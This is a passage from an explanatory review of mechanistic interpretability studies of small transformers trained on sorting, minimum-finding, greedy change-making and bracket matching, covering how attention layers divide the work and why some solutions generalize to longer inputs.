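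Deleting two numbers instead of one gives the chance of two successive gaps of 1, which is $K(K-1)/N(N-1)$, and so on for longer runs. For numbers from 1 to 256:

| | 16 numbers | 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| Chance that a gap is 1 | 6.25% | 50% |
| Chance that two successive gaps are 1 | 0.37% | 24.9% |
| Chance that three successive gaps are 1 | 0.02% | 12.4% |

Gatmiry and colleagues describe small gaps as rare at the training length, but clusters of them are much rarer than single ones. A 16-number list has 15 gaps, and on average 0.94 of them are gaps of 1, so single small gaps appear often in training. A network can therefore sort random 16-number lists almost perfectly without being reliable on stretches with several close numbers in a row, which are common in a list of 128.

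### Lists of consecutive numbers

A shuffled list of 16 consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116, is as crowded as possible without being longer than the training lists. Only 241 of the roughly $10^{25}$ possible sets of 16 numbers are consecutive, so the networks almost certainly never saw one in training. Single-stage networks fail to sort such lists, and two-stage networks succeed. This is the best evidence for the gap explanation, because list length can't explain the single-stage networks' failure.

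To test the explanation further, Gatmiry and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of several list lengths from 4 to 64, with numbers up to 256. They tested each network on lists of its training length that contained a run of consecutive numbers. Two-stage networks trained on lists of at least 12 numbers made no errors within the run, however long it was. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of tokens right when the whole list was consecutive. If errors are independent, these networks would sort only about 3% of such lists without a mistake.

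Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 numbers, however, got 100% of tokens right on fully consecutive lists, so the single-stage method can sort such lists. A quarter of the gaps in a random 64-number list are 1, so the training data for these networks contained many more close numbers.

Training on longer lists also has a drawback, because large gaps become rare. In tests on lists with one wide gap, every network handled gaps up to a certain size and failed abruptly beyond it. The limit was lower for networks trained on longer lists, and usually higher for two-stage networks than for single-stage networks trained on lists of the same length.

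Even networks that use both attention layers can fail on longer lists. All the two-stage networks trained on lists of at least 16 numbers sorted the longest lists essentially perfectly, but with shorter training lists the results varied and no network was perfect. The gap explanation predicts this, because only 1.6% of gaps in a list of 4 numbers are 1, so even a two-stage network is trained on few gaps of that size.

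### Close numbers and spread-out attention

In the earlier paper *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to sort up to eight numbers between 0 and 255. The networks confused close numbers such as 53 and 54. On longer lists, their attention spread out and they often output the same number repeatedly. A standard transformer sorted fewer than 10% of 100-number lists correctly. When the researchers added a mechanism that hides numbers already in the output, the network sorted lists of 100 without error. Gatmiry and colleagues connect the difficulty with close numbers to the difficulty with long lists, pointing out that longer lists contain closer numbers.

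If a head's highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, its attention must spread out on long enough lists, because no item in a list of $n$ can receive more than $e^{\delta}/n$ of it. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that the scores of a transformer with a finite vocabulary always have such a limit. They also trained a network with one head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size but moved toward equal weights on larger ones.

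The theorem does not make failure inevitable in Gatmiry and colleagues' task, because a list of distinct numbers cannot be longer than $N$. Two-stage networks also use softmax attention, and they sort lists of that length. For a sorting head, the distance between numbers may matter more than how many there are. Suppose a head ignores smaller numbers and its score falls by 0.2 for every step above the current number. If the larger numbers in a long list are all $m$ apart, the successor's share of the attention is about

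$$1 - e^{-0.2m}$$

The share is 95% for gaps of 15, 33% for gaps of 2 and 18% for gaps of 1. Adding more numbers at the far end of the list barely changes these shares.

In this example, sharper attention would solve the problem because the successor still has the highest score. It would not help if another number scored higher. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, found this second kind of error in networks trained to pick the highest-priority item from sets of up to 16. The networks gave every item of a given class a small bonus or penalty, worth a few thousandths of the priority range. Two items in a set of 16 are seldom close enough for this to matter, so training does not remove the error. In sets of 4,096, neighboring priorities differ by less than this error. Even when Mohsenvand made the networks attend only to the top-scoring item, they were right on 36.3% of these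 sets. His networks did worse than published ones of the same design, so the result is better evidence of why such failures happen than of how often.

Single-stage sorting networks seem to have both problems, since their attention covers more numbers as lists grow and the number with the most attention is sometimes wrong. The results with consecutive numbers don't show which problem causes more of the errors. One way to find out would be to multiply all the attention scores in a trained single-stage network by a constant and see which errors disappear.

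### Steering the outcome with the starting weights

Gatmiry and colleagues found that they could choose which solution nearly all networks would learn if they changed the starting scale. This is the standard deviation of a layer's random weights before training. They trained 100 networks for each setting on lists of 16 numbers, with values up to 128.

| Starting scale, first layer | Starting scale, second layer | Two-stage networks |
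|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

With 100 networks, the 26% figure is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Changing one layer's scale by 20% or 30% has a much larger effect.

The researchers' explanation is that a layer with larger starting weights initially receives larger gradients, which determine how much training changes each weight, and so develops useful structure sooner. If the first attention layer learns to sort before the second becomes useful, little error remains to train the second. This fits the observation that the second layer of single-stage networks almost never attends to the right number, but the order of events is still a conjecture. Recording both layers' attention patterns during training would test it.

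Pushing the second layer's scale as far as 0.013 has a small drawback, because a few of the resulting networks count as two-stage but do less well on longer lists. The worst of them seemed to rely on the second layer more than the first, without the usual split of small and large gaps between the layers.

Changing both scales together has a less predictable effect. With very small starting weights, each solution appeared about half the time, and with very large ones nearly all networks were single-stage. At scales in between, sometimes one solution was more common and sometimes the other. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the starting scale influenced whether a transformer learned a general solution or memorized its training data. Memorization can't explain the difference between the sorting networks, because lists almost never repeated during their training.

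### Vocabulary size and embedding width

The task and the size of the network also affect which solution appears. Nearly all networks were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, but most were two-stage when they went up to 512. The researchers suggest that one attention layer has more difficulty distinguishing consecutive numbers when more numbers share the same embedding space.

Two-stage networks are most common where small gaps are rarest, so more practice with small gaps cannot explain this trend. In 16-number lists, a gap has a 25% chance of being 1 when the numbers go up to 64, but only a 3.1% chance when they go up to 512. Gaps help explain which solution works on longer lists, but they don't by themselves explain which solution training finds.

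Wider embeddings have the opposite effect from larger vocabularies. With numbers up to 256, all the networks with 32-dimensional embeddings were two-stage, and none with 80-dimensional embeddings were. The split was even at a width between 60 and 62 dimensions. Gatmiry and colleagues think that wider embeddings let a network separate numbers with smaller weights, which are easier to reach when training starts from small weights. On this view, networks use their second attention layer when the task is hard relative to their capacity.

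The share of two-stage networks did not rise or fall steadily as the training lists got longer. No network switched from one solution to the other when the researchers continued the width experiment from 60,000 to 100,000 steps, though 16 of 775 stopped solving the task.

### More layers and more heads

Four-layer networks learned four kinds of solution, which needed only the first attention layer, the first two, the first three, or all four. Fourteen networks sorted with the first attention layer alone, and all of them had started with smaller weights in the later layers. These networks failed on longer lists, while those that used two or more attention layers succeeded. Gatmiry and colleagues did not work out how the deeper solutions function, but their brief look suggested that the way two-layer networks split the task between layers does not extend neatly to four-layer networks.

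Adding a second head to each layer gave a result that changes the interpretation of the whole experiment. These networks had 64-number embeddings and trained on 16-number lists:

| Design | Needs the second attention layer | Works on longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, one head each | depends on the seed | only the two-stage networks |
| Two layers, two heads each | never | yes |
| One layer, one head | has only one layer | no |
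| One layer, two heads | has only one layer | yes |

The single-stage failure is therefore specific to networks with one head per layer. A second head in the same layer prevents it, so a network can sort longer lists without one attention layer building on another. The one-layer results also rule out the second MLP as the explanation. Two attention patterns seem to be enough, perhaps because each can cover a different range of numbers or gaps. Urdshals and Urdshals found that two heads in one layer often divide the number range, but it is unclear whether the heads do the same here.

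Extra heads go unused less often than extra layers do. In all 20 one-layer networks with two heads, removing just one head destroyed most of the accuracy, even though either head would have been large enough to sort alone. Networks with four or eight heads per layer more often had unneeded heads. The explanation for the effect of starting scale may also apply to heads. Two heads in the same layer start with weights of the same scale and read the same input, so neither is likely to solve the task long before the other develops.

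### Finding the minimum

Gatmiry and colleagues next trained the same two-layer design to output only the smallest number in a list. The lists again had 16 numbers, but they went up to 4,096 and could repeat. Repeats do not prevent a one-layer solution here, because the answer doesn't depend on how many times a number appears.

On this task too, some networks needed their second attention layer and others did not. But on longer lists, the single-stage networks did better than the two-stage ones, the reverse of the result for sorting.

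The two kinds of network fail on different inputs. Two-stage networks do worse when many numbers are close to the minimum. Single-stage networks handle those lists better but have more trouble with duplicates. The researchers suggest that duplicates require more precise attention scores. Suppose the minimum has a score of $a_1$ and the second-smallest number appears $n$ times, each time with a score of $a_2$. The minimum gets more attention than all these copies together only if

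$$e^{a_1} > n e^{a_2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a_1 - a_2 > \log n$$

With one copy, any positive margin is enough. A margin of 2 is enough for seven copies but not for eight, because $\log 8$ is about 2.08. A second attention layer might help create a larger margin. The minimum gets most of the attention only if the inequality holds, but the model may still answer correctly when it doesn't, since the MLPs may be able to pick the minimum out of a mixture.

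Nearly every long list has numbers crowded around the minimum, where two-stage networks are weak, but relatively few have a duplicate of the second-smallest number, which is where single-stage networks have trouble. In a random list of 16 numbers up to 4,096, about 0.2 other numbers on average are within 50 of the minimum, and the chance of such a duplicate is about 0.2%. In a list of 512, about six other numbers are that close, while the chance of such a duplicate is still only about 6%.

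The margin argument does not explain why two-stage networks have trouble with crowded lists in this task but handle them well in sorting. Finding the minimum is simpler than sorting because the network makes its prediction at the separator, so the head can always favor smaller numbers. A sorting head must also exclude the numbers already in the output, which change at every step. A single attention layer may therefore be able to learn a more reliable ranking for the minimum than for successors. The researchers leave the mechanism for future work.

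### Greedy coin denomination

The third task is to make change by repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits. The input is a set of distinct coin values, a separator and a target amount, and the network outputs the amount left after each coin. With coins of 1, 3 and 4 and a target of 6, the rule takes 4, 1 and 1, so the correct output is 2, 1, 0. (Two coins of 3 would make the same change with fewer coins, but the task requires the greedy rule.) The search resembles sorting in reverse, because the network must find the largest available number that does not exceed the current one, but here it must also subtract the number it finds.

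Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on sets of eight coins and tested them on larger sets. As in sorting, networks that depended more on their second attention layer tended to do better on larger sets, but the correlation was weaker. Accuracy after removing that layer varied much more continuously than in sorting, so the networks don't divide cleanly into single-stage and two-stage.

For both tasks, the researchers chose a vocabulary size and an initialization scale that made about half the networks need the second attention layer. The proportions are therefore weak evidence of which solution training would normally favor. Comparing how well the two kinds of network generalize within each task is still informative.

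### Do simpler solutions generalize better?

Researchers often attribute neural networks' success on new data to a simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find simple solutions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah (2020) objects that simplicity remains a vague notion and that the bias can hurt generalization, because a network may rely on the simplest useful feature even when more complex ones predict better. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) accepts that the bias works well on average but finds that other biases suit some tasks better.

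If simplicity means using fewer attention layers, minimum-finding supports the view that simpler solutions generalize better, but sorting with one head per layer contradicts it. The networks with two heads per layer show that, even for sorting, the number of layers alone doesn't determine how well a solution generalizes. For both tasks, it is more useful to ask which inputs a solution gets wrong and whether longer lists contain more of them.

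Two-stage networks have a more complex mechanism than single-stage networks, but the function they compute is simpler to describe. On almost every list, they follow the short rule "output the smallest number larger than the current one." An accurate description of a single-stage network would need the same rule plus exceptions for crowded stretches.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) use program length to predict generalization. They write the programs in RASP-L, a version of RASP that leaves out operations they consider hard for transformers to learn. They conjecture that a transformer will probably work on inputs longer than those it was trained on if a simple RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out shorter programs that work only on the training inputs. Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, and their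 networks sorted lists of 50 items well when the longest training lists had at least 35.

The results from single-stage networks don't refute this conjecture. Gatmiry and colleagues trained each network on lists of only one length, so their data may not have been varied enough. Zhou and colleagues trained on lists of many lengths, and in their counting task, networks trained on only one length did not generalize at all. But two-stage networks learned the general rule from the same lists as the single-stage networks, so the task and the data do not determine whether a network learns it. Cai and colleagues likewise attribute the differences between their five seeds entirely to the starting weights.

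More recent theory refines the idea but does not remove this gap. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes a framework based on C-RASP, another language in the RASP family, as the most predictive account of length generalization so far. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can learn length-generalizing transformers in the general case, and notes that practical results are often sensitive to initialization.

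Whether training favors simple solutions again depends on how simplicity is measured. *ALTA* (2024) compared trained transformers with two programs for the same task, one with 7 rules and one with 31. The networks behaved more like the 31-rule program, which needs fewer layers. Even the preference for fewer layers was unreliable in Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments. With equal starting scales of 0.01, 74% of the two-layer networks sorted with one attention layer, but none of the four-layer networks did.

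Urdshals and Urdshals use another measure, the local learning coefficient, which is low when many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. Comparing this coefficient between single-stage and two-stage networks of the same size would show whether the solution with fewer working parts is also simpler by this measure.

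## How the first attention layer helps the second

Two-layer transformers need both attention layers to sort a list, but removing a layer doesn't show what it contributes. Gatmiry and colleagues find that the layers partly divide the work according to the gap between the current number and its successor, the next number in sorted order. The first layer can often find the successor when the gap is small, while the network depends on the second layer when the gap is large. The researchers think that at intermediate gaps, the first layer also gives the second an upper limit for its search.

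### Close and distant successors

Without their second attention layer, most two-stage networks still make no errors at a gap of 1, but a minority make some. Two-stage networks therefore differ in how much they use the second layer for close successors.

Gatmiry and colleagues also measured how accuracy without the second attention layer varied with the current number. At a gap of 1, accuracy was near chance when the current number was small, rose steeply around 150, and was close to 100% above about 250. At a gap of 10, it leveled off near 70%, and at a gap of 50, it was near zero for every current number. A network that makes no errors at a gap of 1 can't also fail on small numbers at that gap, so these results must include networks from the minority. It is unclear why the size of the current number matters.

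The first layer's shift of attention toward the separator at large gaps also suggests a division by gap. The researchers think the separator may be an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a sink must receive high attention and contribute little information for the amount it receives. The separator might not meet the second condition, because strong attention to it could itself indicate that no close successor exists.

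### Redirecting each layer separately

Gatmiry and colleagues tested which layer controls the answer by redirecting attention in 23 two-stage networks that sort lists of 32 numbers with values up to 512. In one experiment they redirected the first layer's attention, but only along its direct route to the output, which bypasses the second attention layer. In the other they redirected the second layer's attention.

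The first experiment resembles a method from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) for measuring a head's direct effect on the output of GPT-2 small. That method holds the other heads' outputs fixed and recomputes the MLPs, so the head can't affect the answer by changing where later heads attend.

On average, redirecting the second layer changed the answer almost every time at all six gap sizes. Redirecting the first layer's direct route worked only at small gaps. Its success rate had fallen substantially at a gap of 10 and was near zero at 20.

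At a gap of 1, the results varied widely between networks. On about 20% of inputs, each intervention succeeded on its own. If the second layer's success rate was close to 100% at this gap too, the first layer's must have been about 20%. The researchers compare the two routes to votes that together determine the answer. The comparison fits small gaps, but at large gaps only the second layer's route affects the answer.

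The first layer's "direct" route still passes through the MLPs. In 17 two-stage networks, the researchers deleted the first attention layer's output from the residual stream as soon as the first MLP had received it. At least 98.5% of predictions stayed the same in every network. In 12 of the 17, also subtracting the first MLP's output just before the readout changed at most 9% of predictions, so the first attention layer's direct influence in these networks probably runs from the first MLP to the second. In the other five, this subtraction changed more than half of the predictions, so the readout still depended on the first MLP's output.

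### A hint for the second layer

At average gaps, the first attention layer of a two-stage network attends most to the correct next number about 86% of the time. The second attention layer does so about 99.5% of the time. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the second layer is more accurate because the first layer gives it a hint:

1. At the position of the current number $z$, the first attention layer attends to some larger number $x$ in the input.
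2. The first MLP combines information about $z$ and $x$.
3. The second attention layer computes its query from the result. This query gives high scores mainly to numbers between $z$ and $x$.
4. The second layer attends to a number in that range, ideally the smallest one above $z$.

Suppose the current number is 250 and the numbers still to come are 262, 281, 340 and 455. If the first layer attends to 281 by mistake, the range from 250 to 281 still contains the correct answer, 262. The second layer no longer has to rule out 340 and 455, but it must still select 262 over 281. If the first layer attends to 262, only one candidate remains.

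To isolate this effect, the researchers consider a simplified case in which the first layer puts all its attention on one number at each position. The second layer's score for a candidate $t$ then depends on four numbers:

$$s(z, x, t, y) = q(z, x)^T k(t, y)$$

Here $x$ is the number that the first layer attends to at the position of $z$, and $y$ is the number it attends to at the position of $t$. The query is

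$$q(z,x) = W_Q^{(2)}\,\text{LN}\big(\text{MLP}_1(\text{LN}(e_z + V_x))\big)$$

where $e_z$ is the embedding of $z$, $V_x$ is what the first attention layer adds when it attends only to $x$, and LN is layer normalization. The key has the same form, with $t$ and $y$ in place of $z$ and $x$ and the second layer's key matrix in place of its query matrix.

This formula uses only the first MLP's output, although the second attention layer also receives the embedding and the first attention layer's output. To test this simplification, the researchers gave the second attention layer only the MLP output in 15 two-stage networks. In 13 of them, the attention weights changed by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 2, and whole-list accuracy fell by at most 0.05%. Attention changed more in the other two, by 0.13 and 0.30, so the formula describes them less well. Both used numbers up to 1,024, but other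 networks with the same vocabulary did not have this problem.

### Why the score hardly depends on $y$

For a fixed $z$, the plotted score changed strongly with $x$ but hardly at all with $y$. The hint therefore reaches the second layer through the query, not the keys.

At the position of an input number, the causal mask lets the first layer attend only to that number and the numbers before it in the shuffled list. What it attends to there depends partly on the order of the shuffle, which is irrelevant to sorting. If $y$ had a large effect on the keys, 262 could get a high score in one shuffle of a list and a low score in another. Because $y$ has almost no effect on the keys, each number has nearly the same key in every shuffle, which suits sorting.

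The second layer's query depends on two numbers, the current one and the hint from the first layer. A first-layer head's QK table has one row of scores for each current number, while the second layer has a different row for each combination of current number and hint. The hint can therefore change how the second layer ranks the same candidates.

In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues call this interaction Q-composition, because the first layer's output changes the second layer's queries. The first head in Li and McClelland's networks, which attends to items of the current shape, may also supply context to the query in this way. Induction heads instead rely on K-composition, in which the first layer's output changes the keys at the positions the second layer attends to.

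Layers can also work together through attention scores without any MLPs. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small networks to read three names, two of them the same, and output the name that appears only once. A network with two layers and one head per layer passed information between layers mainly through queries and keys. The task doesn't require this interaction, though, because a one-layer network with two heads also solved it perfectly. Sorting longer lists doesn't require interaction between layers either, since two heads in one layer are enough.

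### The search around 250

Gatmiry and colleagues next fixed the current number at 250, an arbitrary choice, and varied the number $x$ that the first layer attended to. For each $x$, they recorded which number the second layer attended to most and averaged the results over 23 networks.

This preferred number usually lay between 250 and $x$, seldom exceeded $x$, and rose fairly steadily as $x$ rose. The researchers call this pattern windowed monotonicity. But once $x$ was far above 250, the preferred number leveled off at about 300.

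They suggest that the second layer follows the hint only to a limited extent and otherwise stays close to the current number, perhaps because distant hints are very rare in training. This is plausible because in random lists of 32 numbers up to 512, only about 3% of the gaps between a number and its successor are larger than 50. Distant hints must be somewhat more common than such gaps, since the first layer sometimes attends to numbers beyond the successor.

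The pattern also fails when $x$ is very close to 250. This limits what the hint can explain, because very long lists have mostly small gaps. The researchers therefore propose that the hint helps mainly at intermediate gaps, which are common in lists of the training length and in moderately long ones. On the longest lists, the first layer's ability to find close successors by itself probably matters more.

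That ability can't be the whole explanation either. A minority of two-stage networks lose accuracy at a gap of 1 without their second attention layer, yet nearly all two-stage networks trained on lists of at least 16 numbers sort the longest lists almost perfectly. The minority presumably use the second layer for close successors too.

### When the first layer attends to several numbers

The first layer usually spreads its attention over two or three numbers, not the single number assumed in the experiments so far, so the hint is a mixture. If it contains 262, 281 and 300, the second layer could in principle respond to their average, 281, which would be a poor guide to the successor.

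To check this, the researchers split the first layer's attention equally among two, three or four evenly spaced numbers, with steps of 1, 5 or 20. Which number the second layer attended to most depended mainly on the smallest number in the set, and hardly at all on how many numbers there were or how far apart they were. The upper limit worked in much the same way even with four numbers spread over a range of 60.

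This is useful for sorting because the successor is the smallest number still to come. If the first layer also attends to some larger numbers, they interfere little. In a real network, though, the weights are seldom equal, and a mixture with 10% of its weight on the successor and 90% on a larger number might have a different effect.

### How strong the evidence for the hint is

These interventions show that the first layer's choice of $x$ affects where the second layer attends, but not that this is why the second layer is more accurate. Gatmiry and colleagues present that explanation as a hypothesis, along with the idea that a smaller search helps on longer lists.

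The attention scores also give some evidence that the first layer provides a hint about which range of numbers the second should rank. When the current number is 250, the first layer's scores are noisy across all 512 numbers, while the second layer's scores are smoother within the range that the hint selects. This is what one would expect if the hint makes ranking easier, because a network that only has to rank the numbers in a short range can tolerate large errors elsewhere. But the second layer also receives its input after an extra MLP, which might make its scores smoother even without a hint.

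A more direct test would replace the hint in the second layer's query with its average over many inputs, leaving the first layer's direct route unchanged. If the hint accounts for the difference between 86% and 99.5%, the second layer should attend to the wrong number more often, especially at intermediate gaps. If only the extra MLP matters, the second layer's accuracy should change little.

Even the second layer's attention is less accurate than the network as a whole. The second layer attends most to the right number 99.5% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would attend most to the wrong number at least once in about 8% of 16-number lists. Two-stage networks sort essentially all lists of that length correctly, so the second MLP, the first layer's direct route or both must correct most of these errors.

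### Candidate sets

A network can also make the correct choice easier by attending to fewer numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues call the tokens that receive more than 4% of a layer's attention its candidate set. At the training length, both layers of two-stage networks have about 1.5 candidates on average, compared with 3.6 in the first layer of single-stage networks. At eight times that length, the first layer has about 3.1 candidates in two-stage networks and 8.7 in single-stage networks.

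In two-stage networks, the second layer's candidate set grows faster than the first's as lists get longer, reaching about six tokens at 16 times the training length. On very long lists, where most gaps are small, the first layer is therefore more focused than the second. This fits the layers' division of work by gap size, since the researchers expect the first layer to matter most on such lists.

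Counting candidates is only a rough measure of focus. At most 24 tokens can each receive more than 4% of the attention, and a head that spread its attention evenly over 30 tokens would have no candidates. The count also doesn't show whether the successor is among the candidates or has the largest weight.

Differences between networks provide some evidence that focus and the division by gap both matter. Two-stage networks trained only on lists of four numbers varied widely in how well they sorted longer lists. Their accuracy on lists of 256 numbers had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of first-layer attention that went to input numbers at a gap of 1, which accounts for about 59% of the variation in accuracy. Networks with smaller candidate sets in the second layer were also more accurate, with a similarly strong correlation. These attention patterns could still be side effects of something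 else, such as more accurate embeddings, that improves both attention and sorting.

### Attention dispersion

Candidate sets grow partly because of attention dispersion, the tendency of softmax attention to spread out as lists get longer. This happens because no token's share of the attention can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ is the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ in the language model Gemma 2B on an input of about 4,000 tokens and found an average of 5.7 across the attention heads. In a head with that difference, no token can receive more than about 7% of the attention.

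Their small network for finding the largest item in a set became less accurate as sets grew. It was right on 98.6% of sets of 16 items, the largest size in training, but on 89.7% of sets of 128, 53.8% of sets of 1,024 and 12.4% of sets of 16,384. Larger sets also contain more items close to the maximum, so dispersion may not account for the whole drop.

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the hint is one way for a network to counteract dispersion. Suppose the successor scores 3 points above every other larger number in the list. It receives 67% of the attention if there are 10 other larger numbers, but only 17% if there are 100. If the hint then lowers the scores of 97 of those 100 numbers by 5 points because they are above the upper limit, the successor's share rises to 85%.

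The upper limit can also adjust to how closely the numbers are spaced. If the first layer attends to the second number after the current one, the range contains two candidates whether the list has 16 numbers or 128, but the range is narrower in the longer list. This advantage lasts only while the first layer's attention stays near the successor and the hint is far enough from the current number for the second layer to use.

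The hint helps less with a second problem, a small difference between the two highest scores. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) treats this difference separately from dispersion because it doesn't depend on the softmax. If 262 and 263 are both within the range and have the same score, excluding the larger numbers doesn't help the head choose between them.

### Other ways to keep attention focused

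Veličković and colleagues tried to reduce dispersion by making the softmax sharper when a head's attention was too spread out, without retraining the network. On sets of 1,024 items, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7%, so most of the errors remained.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) replaces the softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. One version subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights sum to one. For scores of 2, 1.8 and 0.5, the threshold is 1.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Adding another hundred tokens with a score of 0.5 doesn't change these weights, whereas with the softmax it would reduce the first token's share from 49% to 4%. A related version that also adjusts to the length of the input reached 95.3%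 accuracy at recalling stored associations in inputs of about 65,000 tokens, after training on inputs of only 64.

Normalizing the output of attention addresses a different effect. When a head attends equally to a whole list, each token's contribution shrinks as the list grows. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies this in networks that must identify which tokens are missing from a list. Rescaling the head's output made the combined signal stronger again and improved results on longer lists. For sorting, this would help if the successor's signal were merely weak, but not if the head had mixed it with stronger signals from other numbers, because rescaling leaves their proportions unchanged.

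The mask that Yan and colleagues added to their sorting network is closer to the hint, since it also narrows the search. It excludes the small numbers that the network has already output, while the hint reduces attention to numbers far above the current one. Yan and colleagues built the mask into the network and trained it with supervision at each intermediate step, whereas two-stage networks develop the hint during ordinary training on sorted lists.

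## Tests of whether attention patterns show the algorithm

In many of the explanations so far, researchers inferred what the network computes from an attention pattern, such as a head attending to the next number or to items of the current shape. This inference can fail, as in the single-stage networks of Gatmiry and colleagues, which sometimes give the right answer even though the head attends most to the wrong number. Bracket matching is a good task for testing the inference more generally, because researchers can work out mathematically which attention patterns would solve it.

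### Matching brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) criticizes methods that examine one part of a network at a time. The paper's networks predict the next bracket in sequences of round and square brackets that close in the right order, such as "[()]" but not "([)]", with at most four brackets open at once. The test scores only closing brackets, because the rules allow at most one kind of closing bracket at any point.

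A programmer would match brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its closing bracket appears. A network that worked this way would attend to the last bracket that is still open, which is an easy pattern to recognize. Earlier researchers had found such patterns in trained networks and shown that two layers are enough for the task.

Wen and colleagues asked which other patterns would work. They assumed that the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth, meaning the number of brackets open at that point. They looked for a condition on the second layer's attention that allows perfect predictions on sequences of any length. Once a pair of brackets has closed, it has no effect on what can come next, so the two brackets' contributions to the head's output should cancel.

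Let $s_o$ be the attention score of an opening bracket and $s_c$ the score of the bracket that closes it. The condition is

$$s_o - s_c = a$$

where $a$ can differ between pairs but must stay the same whichever closing bracket the network is currently at. If the opening bracket has the value vector $v$, the closing bracket can have the value $-e^{a}v$. Before normalization, the pair then contributes

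$$e^{s_o}v - e^{s_c}e^{a}v = 0$$

In the sequence "([()", the last two brackets cancel, leaving a signal for a round bracket at depth 1 and a square bracket at depth 2. The MLP can pick the deeper one, the square bracket, which the next closing bracket has to match.

The proof that the condition is necessary works by adding more and more closed pairs to a sequence. If each pair leaves a remainder, the remainders accumulate until they outweigh the signal for the open brackets, and the network can no longer predict which bracket to close. This proof assumes that every bracket contributes something to the head's output. For networks that are nearly perfect on sequences of limited length, a similar theorem allows a small remainder, with a limit inversely proportional to the length.

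Infinitely many attention patterns satisfy the condition, since $a$ can take any value. If $a = 0$ for every pair, the head can attend equally to everything, and the value vectors and the MLP match the brackets. The theoretical construction needs a six-layer MLP, which is deeper than usual. But Wen and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and these got more than 99% of closing brackets right, although a plot of their attention would show nothing about brackets.

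By another theorem, the same criticism applies to weights. A large enough random transformer very probably contains an approximation of any given smaller one, which appears once the right weights are set to zero. Two networks that compute different functions can therefore have an identical weight matrix in the same place. The proof constructs these networks by setting weights to zero, so the theorem does not show how often training would produce such matches.

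### How much the trained networks differed

Training might still favor stack-like patterns, even if others would work. To find out, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer from 40 random initializations. All the networks predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on sequences like those in training. The researchers compared the second-layer attention patterns $A$ and $B$ of two networks by adding up their squared differences:

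$$\sum_{i,j}(A_{ij} - B_{ij})^2$$

The following averages are for a sequence with four nested pairs of square brackets followed by four nested pairs of round ones:

| Attention patterns | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Trained networks with position encodings | 2.20 |
| Trained networks without position encodings | 2.27 |
| Trained networks with a fixed first layer that supplies only type and depth | 0.24 |
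| Random patterns | 2.85 |

The first two values are close to the random baseline, and most of the patterns did not look like a stack. The trained networks could have differed much more than this, though. Random weights tend to be spread out, so two random patterns are fairly similar, whereas two heads that put all their weight on different brackets differ by 2 at a single position and could differ by about 30 over the whole sequence.

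The differences were larger in a slightly different design, which the researchers tested on random 19-bracket sequences. The second-layer patterns, where a researcher would look for the stack, differed by 7.7 on average, compared with 3.3 for random patterns. The first-layer patterns differed by only 0.05.

The small value of 0.24 reflects that training usually led to similar second-layer patterns when every network received the same information from its first layer. Changing the learning rate or the form of that information still produced visibly different patterns. Much of the variation between ordinary networks may therefore come from differences in what the first layer passes on, which a plot of second-layer attention does not show.

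Whether closed pairs cancel was more informative than whether the attention pattern looks like a stack. Wen and colleagues trained networks on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets and tested them on sequences of 400 to 500. Networks in which closed pairs canceled less completely did worse on the long sequences. They then added a training loss that penalized the network if its predictions changed when a closed group of brackets came first. With this loss, closed pairs canceled more completely and accuracy on long sequences improved. When they repeated the experiment with sequences that could end before all brackets had closed, the correlation between cancellation and accuracy disappeared, but the extra loss still helped.

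An attention pattern can also look meaningful when it is irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to output each bracket at the position where it appears, and it reached more than 96% accuracy. This task requires no information from other positions, because the residual stream already carries each bracket to the output. Yet one layer attended to closing brackets and another to particular types of bracket, which might suggest that the network was analyzing the nesting.

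None of this rules out reverse-engineering a particular network. Wen and colleagues write that their results do not contradict mechanistic interpretability.

### Is attention an explanation?

Before the work on brackets, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested in *Attention is not Explanation* whether attention weights agree with other measures of how much each input matters, such as the change in the output when one input is removed. They also tested whether a model's prediction changes when its attention weights are shuffled or replaced with very different ones. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the agreement was inconsistent, and many alternative weights led to similar outputs. Wen and colleagues report that Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) pointed out flaws in the design and arguments of some of this work and called for theoretical analysis.

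The result of the second test depends on the network. In Gatmiry and colleagues' two-stage sorting networks, redirecting the second layer's attention nearly always changed the answer, so attention clearly matters there. This shows where the answer came from, but not how the network found the right place to attend.

### Similar test losses, different behavior

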